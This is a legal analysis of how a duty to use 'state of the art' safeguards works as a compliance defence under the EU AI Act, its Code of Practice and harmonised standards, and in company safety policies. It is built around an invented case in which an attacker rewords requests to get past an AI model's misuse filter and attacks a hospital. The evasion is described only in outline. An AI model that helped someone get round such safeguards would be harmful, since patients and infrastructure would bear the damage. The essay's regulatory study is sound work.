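# State-of-the-art standards as compliance defences in AI regulation

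## How a duty to use the best available safeguards can protect the company that owes it

Many laws on technical risk require companies to keep up with the "state of the art", meaning the most advanced level of knowledge or practice at a given time, instead of listing the safeguards they must use. Each company has to work out what that requires for its own product. European law imposes this kind of duty on makers of medical devices and machinery, on companies that process personal data and, since August 2025, on developers of the most capable AI models. The wording varies between laws, and definitions are scarce. Schmitz examined the EU's main IT security laws in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* and found no binding definition in any of them.

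A duty to use the best available safeguards can also protect the company that owes it. If the company causes harm, or a regulator accuses it of a breach, it can argue that it used the best safeguards in existence and that nobody could have done more. How much this defence helps depends on the legal effect that the particular law gives to compliance, and on whether that law requires the best safeguards or a safe product.

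### Why legislators leave the measures open

Laws that refer to the state of the art usually do so because technology develops faster than legislation. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, observes that legislators in many fields have therefore found such references more useful than writing technical requirements into the statute.

The fullest judicial statement of this argument is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor had sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The statute allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology, and a regional court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria. The Constitutional Court disagreed, reasoning that fixed safety rules, if anyone could write them at all,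 would hold back technical development and therefore the protection of the public: "Setting up rigid rules would be regression at the expense of safety." The court acknowledged that an undefined term shifts the job of defining it from the legislature to the agencies and then, once somebody sues, to the courts.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit, which is a rule, with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. The speed limit gives drivers certainty and costs little to enforce. But whoever writes a rule must already know what behaviour is adequate, and companies may follow its wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. Schuett and colleagues think that regulators do not yet know enough to write such rules for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, because much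 of the expertise is inside the companies and many safety practices are still new. They also think a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than it can prescribe one. They therefore recommend starting with principles and adding rules as good practice becomes established.

The EU took roughly this course. Prović, a policy officer at the European Commission's AI Office, describes the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as deliberately broad (*From Code to Compliance*, 2025). The Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models may use to demonstrate compliance, supplies much of the detail. But Prović points out that the code calls for state-of-the-art safety mitigations without describing which ones. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how to determine which mitigations qualify or how to settle competing claims. Eder,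 Oueslati and colleagues set out to fill this gap in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026).

These are good reasons for leaving the method open, but weaker reasons for making "the best method" the test. The principle that Schuett and colleagues offer as a model specifies a result, which is that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level. They add that regulators and independent third parties must closely monitor how developers comply, because developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Without that oversight, the knowledge gap that justified the open term favours the company, because the company knows the most about what was technically possible and an agency that lacks the staff to contradict it may have to accept its account.

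### An invented case

Suppose a provider, the company that develops an AI model and places it on the market under its own name, releases a highly capable model in Europe and the United States. It fits the model with a misuse filter, software that screens requests and answers and blocks those that would help someone do serious harm. No competitor has a better filter, and no published research describes one. Months later, an attacker words requests in a way that gets past the filter and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. Equipment fails, patients are injured, and the attacker copies their records. The provider argues in its defence that no better filter existed.

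The facts leave open whether anybody could have discovered the attacker's method before the release, and whether the risk remaining at release, with the filter in place, was acceptable. Which of these questions matters depends on the legal regime, and under some regimes neither does.

### Five legal effects of compliance

What the provider gains by proving that it had the best filter ranges from a smaller fine to complete protection.

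A reduced penalty is the weakest of these protections. The authority must still prove the breach, and the finding of a breach stands. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's rule on fines for providers of general-purpose models, requires the Commission to find that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The fine may then reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account commitments the provider made in a code of practice, but the article specifies no particular discount. American law on health data is more explicit about what the company must prove. Under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116-321* (2021), a company must demonstrate that it had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous twelve months. The regulator must then consider them, and they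 may lower a fine, end an audit early or soften a settlement. The regulator can still enforce the underlying security rule, but the statute gives it no authority to raise a fine because such practices were missing, so a company loses nothing under this provision by not adopting them.

Compliance helps the company more when it counts as evidence of care, because it then bears on whether there was a breach at all. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. The company may respond by showing that it followed recognised guidance, which the court weighs with the other evidence, but the burden of proof stays with the injured person. A German guide to the state of the art in IT security, published by the industry association TeleTrusT, works in much the same way. The law firm Clyde & Co reports in *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) that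 the guide is not binding, but that auditors and supervisory authorities often refer to it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cautions in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* that the guidelines do not replace an assessment of the individual case. Evidence of care could also matter under the AI Act's fining rule, which requires the Commission to find intent or negligence. The invented provider could offer its filter as evidence that it was not negligent, and if the Commission was persuaded, there would be no fine to reduce.

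A rebuttable presumption shifts part of the burden of proof to the other side. The main European example is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then cites in its Official Journal. Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives high-risk AI systems that follow such standards a presumption of conformity, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains. Once the provider shows that it followed the standard, an authority alleging a breach must show that the provider still failed to meet the legal requirement. The duty remains, as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) stresses, and the standard has this legal effect only if it is cited in the Official Journal. An annex to each standard matches its requirements to particular provisions of the law, which also sets the scope of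 the presumption. Because the presumption depends on following a written text, which need not describe the best safeguard, a provider would get no presumption for using a filter too new for any cited standard, however good the filter was.

An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability even if the claimant has proved the whole claim, but the company must prove the defence. Schmitz gives the example of EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer is not liable for a defective product if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation. The defence is valuable, but proving what nobody could have known is difficult. It also depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not on the quality of the safeguards, so it does not cover a known weakness that nobody could fix.

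Immunity gives the company the strongest protection, because the claim fails without the court deciding whether the company took care. Where the immunity is conditional, as in many safe harbours, the company usually has to prove that it met the conditions. Once it has, the claimant's evidence of carelessness and harm makes no difference. If a legislature granted immunity to every provider that used the best safeguard in existence, the injured patients in the invented case would recover nothing from the provider, even if they could prove that it should never have released the model.

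This ranking is based on what the company wins if it succeeds. Ranking by ease of proof would give a different order, because when the evidence is evenly balanced, a company with a presumption in its favour wins and one relying on an affirmative defence loses. For a provider that did little safety testing or kept poor records, the presumption may well be worth more than the defence.

### Three questions that the defence runs together

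A company that says it used the best available safeguards can mean three different things: that it did what other companies do, that it did the best that could be done, or that the result was safe enough.

The German Federal Constitutional Court distinguished common practice from best practice in the Kalkar case. When a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, an agency or court need only find out what most practitioners think. That is easy to check, but it lags behind the technology. A reference to the state of the art requires neither general recognition nor practical confirmation, but it makes the facts harder to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to existing scientific knowledge, which on Schmitz's reading includes the latest findings even if nobody can yet put them into practice.

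When the state-of-the-art standard is applied, it tends to move back towards common practice. The BSI treats sector-specific security standards as an opportunity for an industry to write its own state-of-the-art specifications, and it looks to existing norms and methods that have already succeeded in practice. These are sensible sources of evidence, but Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in winning approval for whatever they regard as best practice, which may not be the state of the art. If every provider ran a weak filter, they would all pass a test based on common practice.

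The invented provider has no difficulty here, since its filter is the best. The remaining question is harder for it, because "best" compares a filter with other filters, while the risk depends on how many people attack it, how often they get through and what they can do then. Suppose that the filter stops 999 of every 1,000 serious attempts. If people make 50 such attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.05 a year, or one in twenty years. If they make 20,000 against the same filter, it is 20 a year. Severity matters as well. The Kalkar judgment accepted that a regulator may license a reactor although nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty, but it required the probability to be as low as possible, and lower still for more serious harm. One success in twenty years may be tolerable if the result is a defaced website but intolerable if it is a mass poisoning.

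| | Remaining risk is acceptable | Remaining risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **No better safeguard exists** | The strongest filter known, on a model that few people try to misuse and that could do only limited damage | The strongest filter known, on a model that thousands of people try to misuse, with grave harm each time one succeeds |
| **A better safeguard exists** | An ordinary filter, on a model too weak to help anyone do serious harm | An ordinary filter, on a model that could help many people do grave harm |

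Whether a company meets a duty to use the state of the art depends only on its row in this table, while a duty to keep risk acceptable depends only on its column. A company in the bottom left cell could therefore break a strict state-of-the-art duty even though its product is harmless. Legislators usually prevent this by requiring safeguards to be proportionate. The EU's data protection law, for instance, has companies weigh the state of the art against the cost of a measure and the level of risk.

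The cell that matters for the defence is the top right, where the provider can truthfully say that no better filter existed. The provider could still have withheld the model or released it to fewer people, whatever the state of filter technology. The Code of Practice addresses this point separately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories set risk acceptance criteria to judge the remaining risk, and allow a safety margin in case somebody circumvents a safeguard. They proceed only if the risk meets the criteria. If it does not, the remedies include restricting use or withdrawing the model.

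A provider can object that this asks too much, because no product is free of risk, the public would lose a useful model, and a company that has done everything technically possible has done nothing blameworthy. The objection is persuasive in the top left cell but much less so in the top right, where the provider chose to expose other people to a risk it could not control. Incentives are another reason to doubt the objection. Schuett and colleagues expect principles to encourage companies to invent better safety measures, and a duty to match the best safeguards gives companies that lag behind a reason to catch up. But it gives the leader little reason to improve, because a company that already has the strongest filter is fully protected, and a stronger one would only raise the standard it must meet next year.

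The hospital attack does not by itself show whether the hypothetical provider's release carried a small risk or a large one, because even a small risk can be expected to lead to a successful attack eventually. A court or regulator would need evidence from before the release of how many attempts the provider expected, how hard its testers had tried to get round the filter, and how much damage it thought a successful attacker could do.

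## What the EU AI Act asks for, and what following its code or standards proves

The phrase "state of the art" has different functions in different articles of the AI Act. In some, it limits a duty, so that a company owes no more than current technology allows. In others, it sets the quality required of a single task, such as testing, and leaves the company's other duties unchanged. Whether a provider benefits from proving that it had the best filter therefore depends on which provision the Commission accuses it of breaching.

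For the invented provider, that is most likely Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Suppose the invented model exceeds this threshold.

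### The duty to test and the duty to mitigate

Article 55(1) contains four obligations, two of which bear directly on the hospital attack. Point (a), as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate its model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. Point (b) requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

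Point (a) uses "state of the art" only to describe evaluation protocols and tools. Point (b) covers safeguards but does not mention the state of the art, technical feasibility or cost. On the plain wording, the duty to mitigate systemic risk is therefore not limited to what the best available techniques can achieve. The sources of risk listed in point (b) support this reading because they include placing the model on the market, which a provider controls regardless of how good the available filters are.

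But point (b) sets no target either. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, and the article does not say by how much. A provider that blocked only one harmful request in ten would still have reduced the risk. The measure of how much is enough has to come from outside the article. A provider would naturally propose the state of the art, but the Code of Practice uses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

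The filter in the invented case is therefore evidence about point (b) but provides very little evidence about point (a). A provider with an excellent filter would still breach point (a) if its testers had used outdated methods to attack it. A provider could also test a poor filter well enough to fully satisfy point (a), then breach point (b) by releasing the model anyway.

Point (a) also requires testing protocols to be both standardised and state of the art, and these requirements can conflict. A protocol becomes standardised once many evaluators have agreed on it, which takes time, while the newest methods are usually used only by the few people who devised them. A provider could therefore miss the first requirement by using only its own latest methods, or the second by relying on a well-established benchmark that has become outdated.

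### Provisions that limit a duty to what is feasible

The EU legislature did write a technological limit into another duty in the Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If an authority complains that a forger removed a watermark, the provider can answer under this wording that nobody had a more robust one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply.

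The rules for high-risk AI systems fall in between. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives software that sorts job applications and software that scores borrowers as examples. Under Article 8, companies must take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when applying the requirements for these systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Article 9, on risk management, more specifically requires providers to design out or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and the remaining risk must also be acceptable. Technical feasibility limits only the duty to reduce risk, so a provider of recruitment software that has done everything feasible and still faces an unacceptable risk has not complied.

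The most recent provision, which applies from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the ban also covers a system that its provider did not intend for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, says that adequate safeguards must align with state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This is the clearest statement in the Act that the best available safeguard can still be inadequate, although the word "reasonable" leaves a provider some room for argument and a recital guides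 the interpretation of an article without being binding by itself.

| Provision | Duty | Reference to available technology | What "nothing better existed" would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(2) | Mark AI-generated content | As far as technically feasible, considering cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art | Most of the accusation, and possibly all of it |
| Article 8 | Meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Generally acknowledged state of the art, as a factor | How strictly to read each requirement |
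| Article 9 | Manage the risks of high-risk systems | Reduction by design as far as technically feasible | The design work, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Article 5(1a) | Keep a system off the market if it foreseeably generates banned sexual material and lacks adequate safeguards | None in the article; a recital mentions state-of-the-art measures | Half of the test of adequacy |
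| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate models with systemic risk | Protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art | Nothing about the filter, because the duty concerns testing |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | None | Nothing that the wording treats as a limit |

### Two official definitions

The Act does not define the state of the art. Two official documents do, and they put it at different levels.

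In June 2025, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Its request defines the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on the consolidated findings of science, technology and experience, which people in the field accept as good practice. Under this definition, the state of the art does not necessarily include the latest research if it is still experimental or the technology is immature.

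The other is the glossary to the Safety and Security Chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the part of the code that deals with systemic risk. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The glossary separately defines best practice as the processes and techniques that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating such risks at a given time. The Commission's definition of the state of the art is therefore roughly the code's definition of best practice, and the code's state of the art is a level above it. In the terms of the Kalkar judgment, the Commission's definition is close to generally recognised technical rules, while the code's definition, like the court's state of the art, does not depend on general recognition.

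The difference could decide a case. Suppose that in the hospital attack, a university group had published a prototype filter that caught this kind of disguised request two months before the release, but no company had yet run it at scale. Under the Commission's definition, the prototype would be experimental, so the provider's older filter could still count as state of the art. Under the code's definition, the prototype would probably be part of the forefront of research, and the provider would be behind it.

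Neither definition governs Article 55(1)(a) directly. The Commission wrote its definition as an instruction to standards bodies working on high-risk systems, and the code's glossary applies only to the code. The Act's wording gives a modest clue. Article 8, Article 50(2) and Article 25(4), which deals with contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, all refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", whereas Article 55(1)(a) omits "generally acknowledged". If the omission was deliberate, tests of the most advanced models have to keep up with methods that the field as a whole has not yet accepted, which fits the code's definition better. But the word "standardised" in Article 55(1)(a) supports the opposite reading. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle the question.

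Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, legal scholars who have written on acceptable risk under the Act, object that the Commission's definition is close to circular. The request requires standards bodies to take the state of the art into account, and the definition equates the state of the art with what people accept as good practice. But companies and auditors look to standards to find out what good practice is, so once a standard exists it becomes the main evidence for its own adequacy. The definition also does not specify whose acceptance counts, or require anyone to show that an accepted practice reduces risk by any particular amount.

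The circularity is only partial, because the definition also requires "consolidated findings" from science and experience. In a mature field such as electrical safety, decades of accident data can show that a convention is bad. General-purpose AI has far fewer such findings, so what counts as state of the art depends more on acceptance.

The code's definition of best practice has the same weakness, but more seriously, because it depends on what the providers themselves accept. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter of the AI Office's code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A practice could therefore become "best" because a dozen regulated companies agreed on it. The code's definition of state of the art avoids this by including research from outside the industry, but is harder to apply with certainty. A regulator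 can ask a dozen companies what they do, whereas identifying the forefront of research requires judging which new results are sound, and experts may well disagree.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Office's code requires the state of the art mostly where a provider has to understand its risks. Measure 1.1 requires a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a provider describes how it manages systemic risk, and Measure 1.3 requires the provider to keep it at least state-of-the-art. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 set the same minimum for evaluating the model, modelling how a risk could turn into harm, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm. Appendix 3 extends this minimum to testing whether safeguards hold up under attack and to elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do, in which testers must at least match the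 skill of the people likely to misuse the model.

Measure 5.1, which covers safety mitigations such as the invented provider's filter, does not contain the phrase. It requires mitigations to be "appropriate", including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative that goes beyond it. A filter is therefore appropriate if it achieves its purpose, regardless of how it ranks against other filters. Under Commitment 5, that purpose is to ensure that the systemic risks from the model are acceptable.

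In the chapter's first recital, the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This explains why Prović can describe the code as calling for state-of-the-art mitigations, although the measure on mitigations never uses the words. "At least" makes the state of the art a minimum, and the definition of "appropriate" expressly allows for cases in which a provider must do more. The exception for less advanced measures is narrow, because it is hard for any test to conclusively rule out a systemic risk.

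Commitment 4 separately requires that a signatory go ahead only if the risks pass its acceptance criteria, which are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must justify why these criteria ensure that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Its safety margin must also allow for what its tests may have missed.

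If the risks are not found acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to add mitigations, repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary. It makes no exception for a signatory with no better mitigations left. In the top right cell of the earlier table, where the best filter leaves an unacceptable risk, a signatory that follows the code does not release the model in that form.

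This constrains the signatory, but how much depends on criteria that the signatory writes itself. The code sets no numerical limit on risk, and Measure 3.4 allows a purely qualitative estimate such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider with lax criteria could judge an alarming risk acceptable and still comply fully with Measure 4.2. The main protection against this is the duty to justify the criteria, and its effectiveness depends on the AI Office's ability to reject a poor justification.

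Much of the evidence a regulator would want from the invented provider should already exist. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, though it may be allowed up to 15 more business days. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, what the limitations of each safety mitigation are, and how the risk with mitigations compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories that rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to keep track of why they chose it. A provider that claims after an attack that it had the best filter should be able to produce the comparison it made before the release. If it cannot, it has a problem under the code even if the claim is true.

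The attack also creates new duties. The provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to a person's health within 15 days. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The report must eventually include a root cause analysis that covers any circumvented safeguard. The signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the code gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, and a provider that kept selling the model unchanged could no longer rely on a risk assessment that the attack had made out of date.

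### What following the code proves

*Article 55*(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it meets its obligations. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, or follow such a standard. If it does neither, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the same options for the duties that all providers of general-purpose models share, such as technical documentation. A company can therefore refuse to sign the code without being in breach, but it then has to show by other means that it complies.

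Commentators disagree about how much a signatory gains. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*, an explainer from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website written before the code was finished, said that compliance with the code would serve as a "presumption of conformity" until more robust standards arrived. If that were right, a signatory that followed the code would win unless the Commission proved a breach of the Act.

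The Act's text does not support this. Its articles say that providers may rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance", and the next sentence says that compliance with harmonised standards "grants providers the presumption of conformity". The legislature would have had no reason to use different wording for codes and standards if both had the same effect. The explainer seems to have conflated the two sentences. In July 2026, the European Union removed most of the remaining doubt with a recital to the Digital Omnibus, which states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital gives this as the reason for a change to the law, so the statement is more than a passing remark.

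The wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), together with the 2026 recital, rules out a presumption of conformity for providers who follow the AI Office's code. People sometimes cite the code's disclaimer that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", but this rules out only immunity. It would be compatible with a presumption like the one attached to a harmonised standard, which an authority can rebut.

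Before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, and so give it "general validity within the Union", as artificialintelligenceact.eu records. The Omnibus abolished this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes its view. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved" code, but according to the recital, providers may rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Commission and the Board assessed the general-purpose code favourably in August 2025.

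Writing about a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, the European Commission said that without such an assessment, adherence would not have "the same legal and supervisory value" as proof. With one, a signatory has recognised evidence of compliance, which ranks above a reduced penalty and below a presumption in legal effect. The Commission also promises to concentrate enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, which makes investigations more predictable and less burdensome. The promise reflects how the Commission intends to use its resources and does not limit its powers.

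The benefit was larger for the year from 2 August 2025, when the AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and not to reproach them for violating the Act for that reason. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the invented provider had released its model in 2024, its first defence to the Commission would be this later deadline rather than its filter.

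The Safety and Security Chapter does contain one presumption, but it concerns only how a company assigns responsibility for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing that risk at every level of the company. The measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a board committee or independent body oversees the work, executives in charge of research or products own the risks, a different executive such as a chief risk officer monitors them, and somebody such as the head of internal audit provides assurance. The arrangement must also suit the risks of the company's models. The presumption applies to a measure in the code, not to an article of the Act. Measure 5.1 has no similar presumption, so no filter, even the best on the market, automatically counts as an appropriate safeguard.

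If the Commission finds an infringement, it must take the provider's code commitments into account when setting a fine under Article 101. A provider that signed the code and kept its commitments can expect credit for them, but breaking them might count against it, because its signature is evidence that it knew what it ought to have done. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

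Suppose the invented provider had signed the code. If it could show that it tested the filter with state-of-the-art methods, set defensible criteria, left a safety margin and found the remaining risk acceptable, it would have good evidence that it complied with both points of Article 55(1). The Commission could still disagree without first having to overcome a presumption, for instance because the provider's estimate of how many people would attack the filter was unreasonably low. If the provider could show only that its filter was the best, it would have proved one fact relevant to Measure 5.1, but it would not have shown that it met Commitment 4.

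### Harmonised standards and the new timetable

A harmonised standard would put the provider in a stronger position. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". According to a recital reproduced by the documentation site Springlex (2024), harmonised standards are normally expected to reflect the state of the art. But a company that follows a cited standard keeps the presumption even if better methods have since appeared, until somebody revises the standard or withdraws the reference.

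Standards also affect whether a manufacturer can assess its own product. Some EU product laws allow this, without an outside body, if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, if such a product contains a high-risk AI system, its manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until those standards or the substitute exist, this cheaper option is unavailable. For cybersecurity, the amendments also add an effect stronger than a presumption. High-risk systems that satisfy the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, and "deemed" does not ordinarily leave room for rebuttal.

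The standards are late. The European Commission's request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. It replaced a May 2023 request on which the standards bodies had already reported significant delays, and they missed the new deadline of 31 August 2025 too. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. One measure asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts before the usual working groups saw them for final comments. This saves time, but it also means fewer people decide what counts as good practice, which is awkward because that definition depends on acceptance.

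The legislature responded to the delay by moving the deadlines for companies. The requirements for high-risk systems should have applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union cited the late arrival of standards and of national authorities as its reasons for postponing them. The Act's main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models |
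| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the requirements applied |

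Other high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. It may therefore be years before the high-risk rules require these systems to reflect the state of the art, however far safety techniques advance in the meantime.

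CEN-CENELEC's target is the end of December 2026, but meeting it would not immediately create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must check each standard against the request and the Act before citing it. The request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little room for another delay. If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can write common specifications to replace them, although under the recital that Springlex reproduces, it should first consider whether the delay is due to the technical complexity of the subject.

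None of this helps the invented provider. The 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, as its title indicates. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to make a further request, but that one concerns the overlap between high-risk requirements and other product laws. Neither request covers a standard on evaluating or mitigating systemic risk in general-purpose models. Unless the Commission makes a separate request, providers of these models cannot use the presumption in Article 40 and must rely on the code or on their own evidence.

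## How a provider could turn the EU wording into a defence

Without a harmonised standard to follow, the hypothetical provider has to argue from the wording of Article 55 and, if it signed the Code of Practice, of the code as well. These texts are vague enough to support at least six arguments. Whether the arguments succeed depends partly on how the Commission and the courts interpret the vague terms, and EU law has principles that help each side.

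Purposive interpretation helps the Commission because signatories of the AI Office's code accept, in a recital, that its commitments are to be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses this method, alongside the wording and context, to work out what the code's rules on internal responsibility require. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. A signatory would contradict the recital it accepted if it interpreted a measure in a way that made the measure achieve nothing.

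The principle of legality helps the provider because a penalty must rest on rules clear enough for a company to foresee what they forbid, and Article 55(1)(b) does not specify how much mitigation is enough. But a rule can be quite vague and still satisfy the principle. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run cartels, although the treaty provision does not mention such helpers. The court reasoned that a professional firm could have foreseen the result with proper advice.

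A provider that did not sign the code benefits most from this principle, because it can argue that nobody told it what level of risk was acceptable. A signatory had to write its own acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1 and can hardly call them unforeseeable. Even so, the Commission fines infringements of the Act, not of the code, so the recital on purposive interpretation cannot widen the offence. Precise criteria also make a signatory easier to catch, which gives it a reason to write vague ones.

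### "Our competitors do the same"

The code treats best practice as one way of making a safeguard "appropriate", and best practice depends on what providers accept. The invented provider could therefore defend itself by showing that every competitor used a similar or weaker filter. A better argument would be about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If three competitors sell equally capable models behind weaker filters, an attacker this provider turned away would have gone to one of them and harmed the hospital anyway. Measure 3.1 gives this argument some support, because it suggests using market analysis of other models' capabilities in risk analysis.

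The definitions help the provider less than they first appear to. A practice counts only if providers accept it as the *best*, so a filter that everybody uses because it is cheap does not qualify, and even best practice must achieve its purpose. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 concern the risks "stemming from the model", which suggests the model's own risk rather than the difference its release makes. The choice of baseline matters because, with four interchangeable models on sale, each provider could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though withdrawing all four would have prevented the attack.

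The argument therefore does not excuse releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable. It is reasonable evidence that the provider was not negligent, and it could reduce a fine.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some companies have put a version of this argument into their own safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Under the framework, the company's leadership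 approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, which is some evidence, though not proof, that the clause still applied.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.

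Anthropic's plan differs most clearly from its recommendation on models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to extend at least its existing protections, which include software that screens requests, to more kinds of use. This clause does not commit Anthropic to adding stronger safeguards alone, but it also does not permit Anthropic to drop safeguards because a competitor has none. A separate set of commitments applies where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations.

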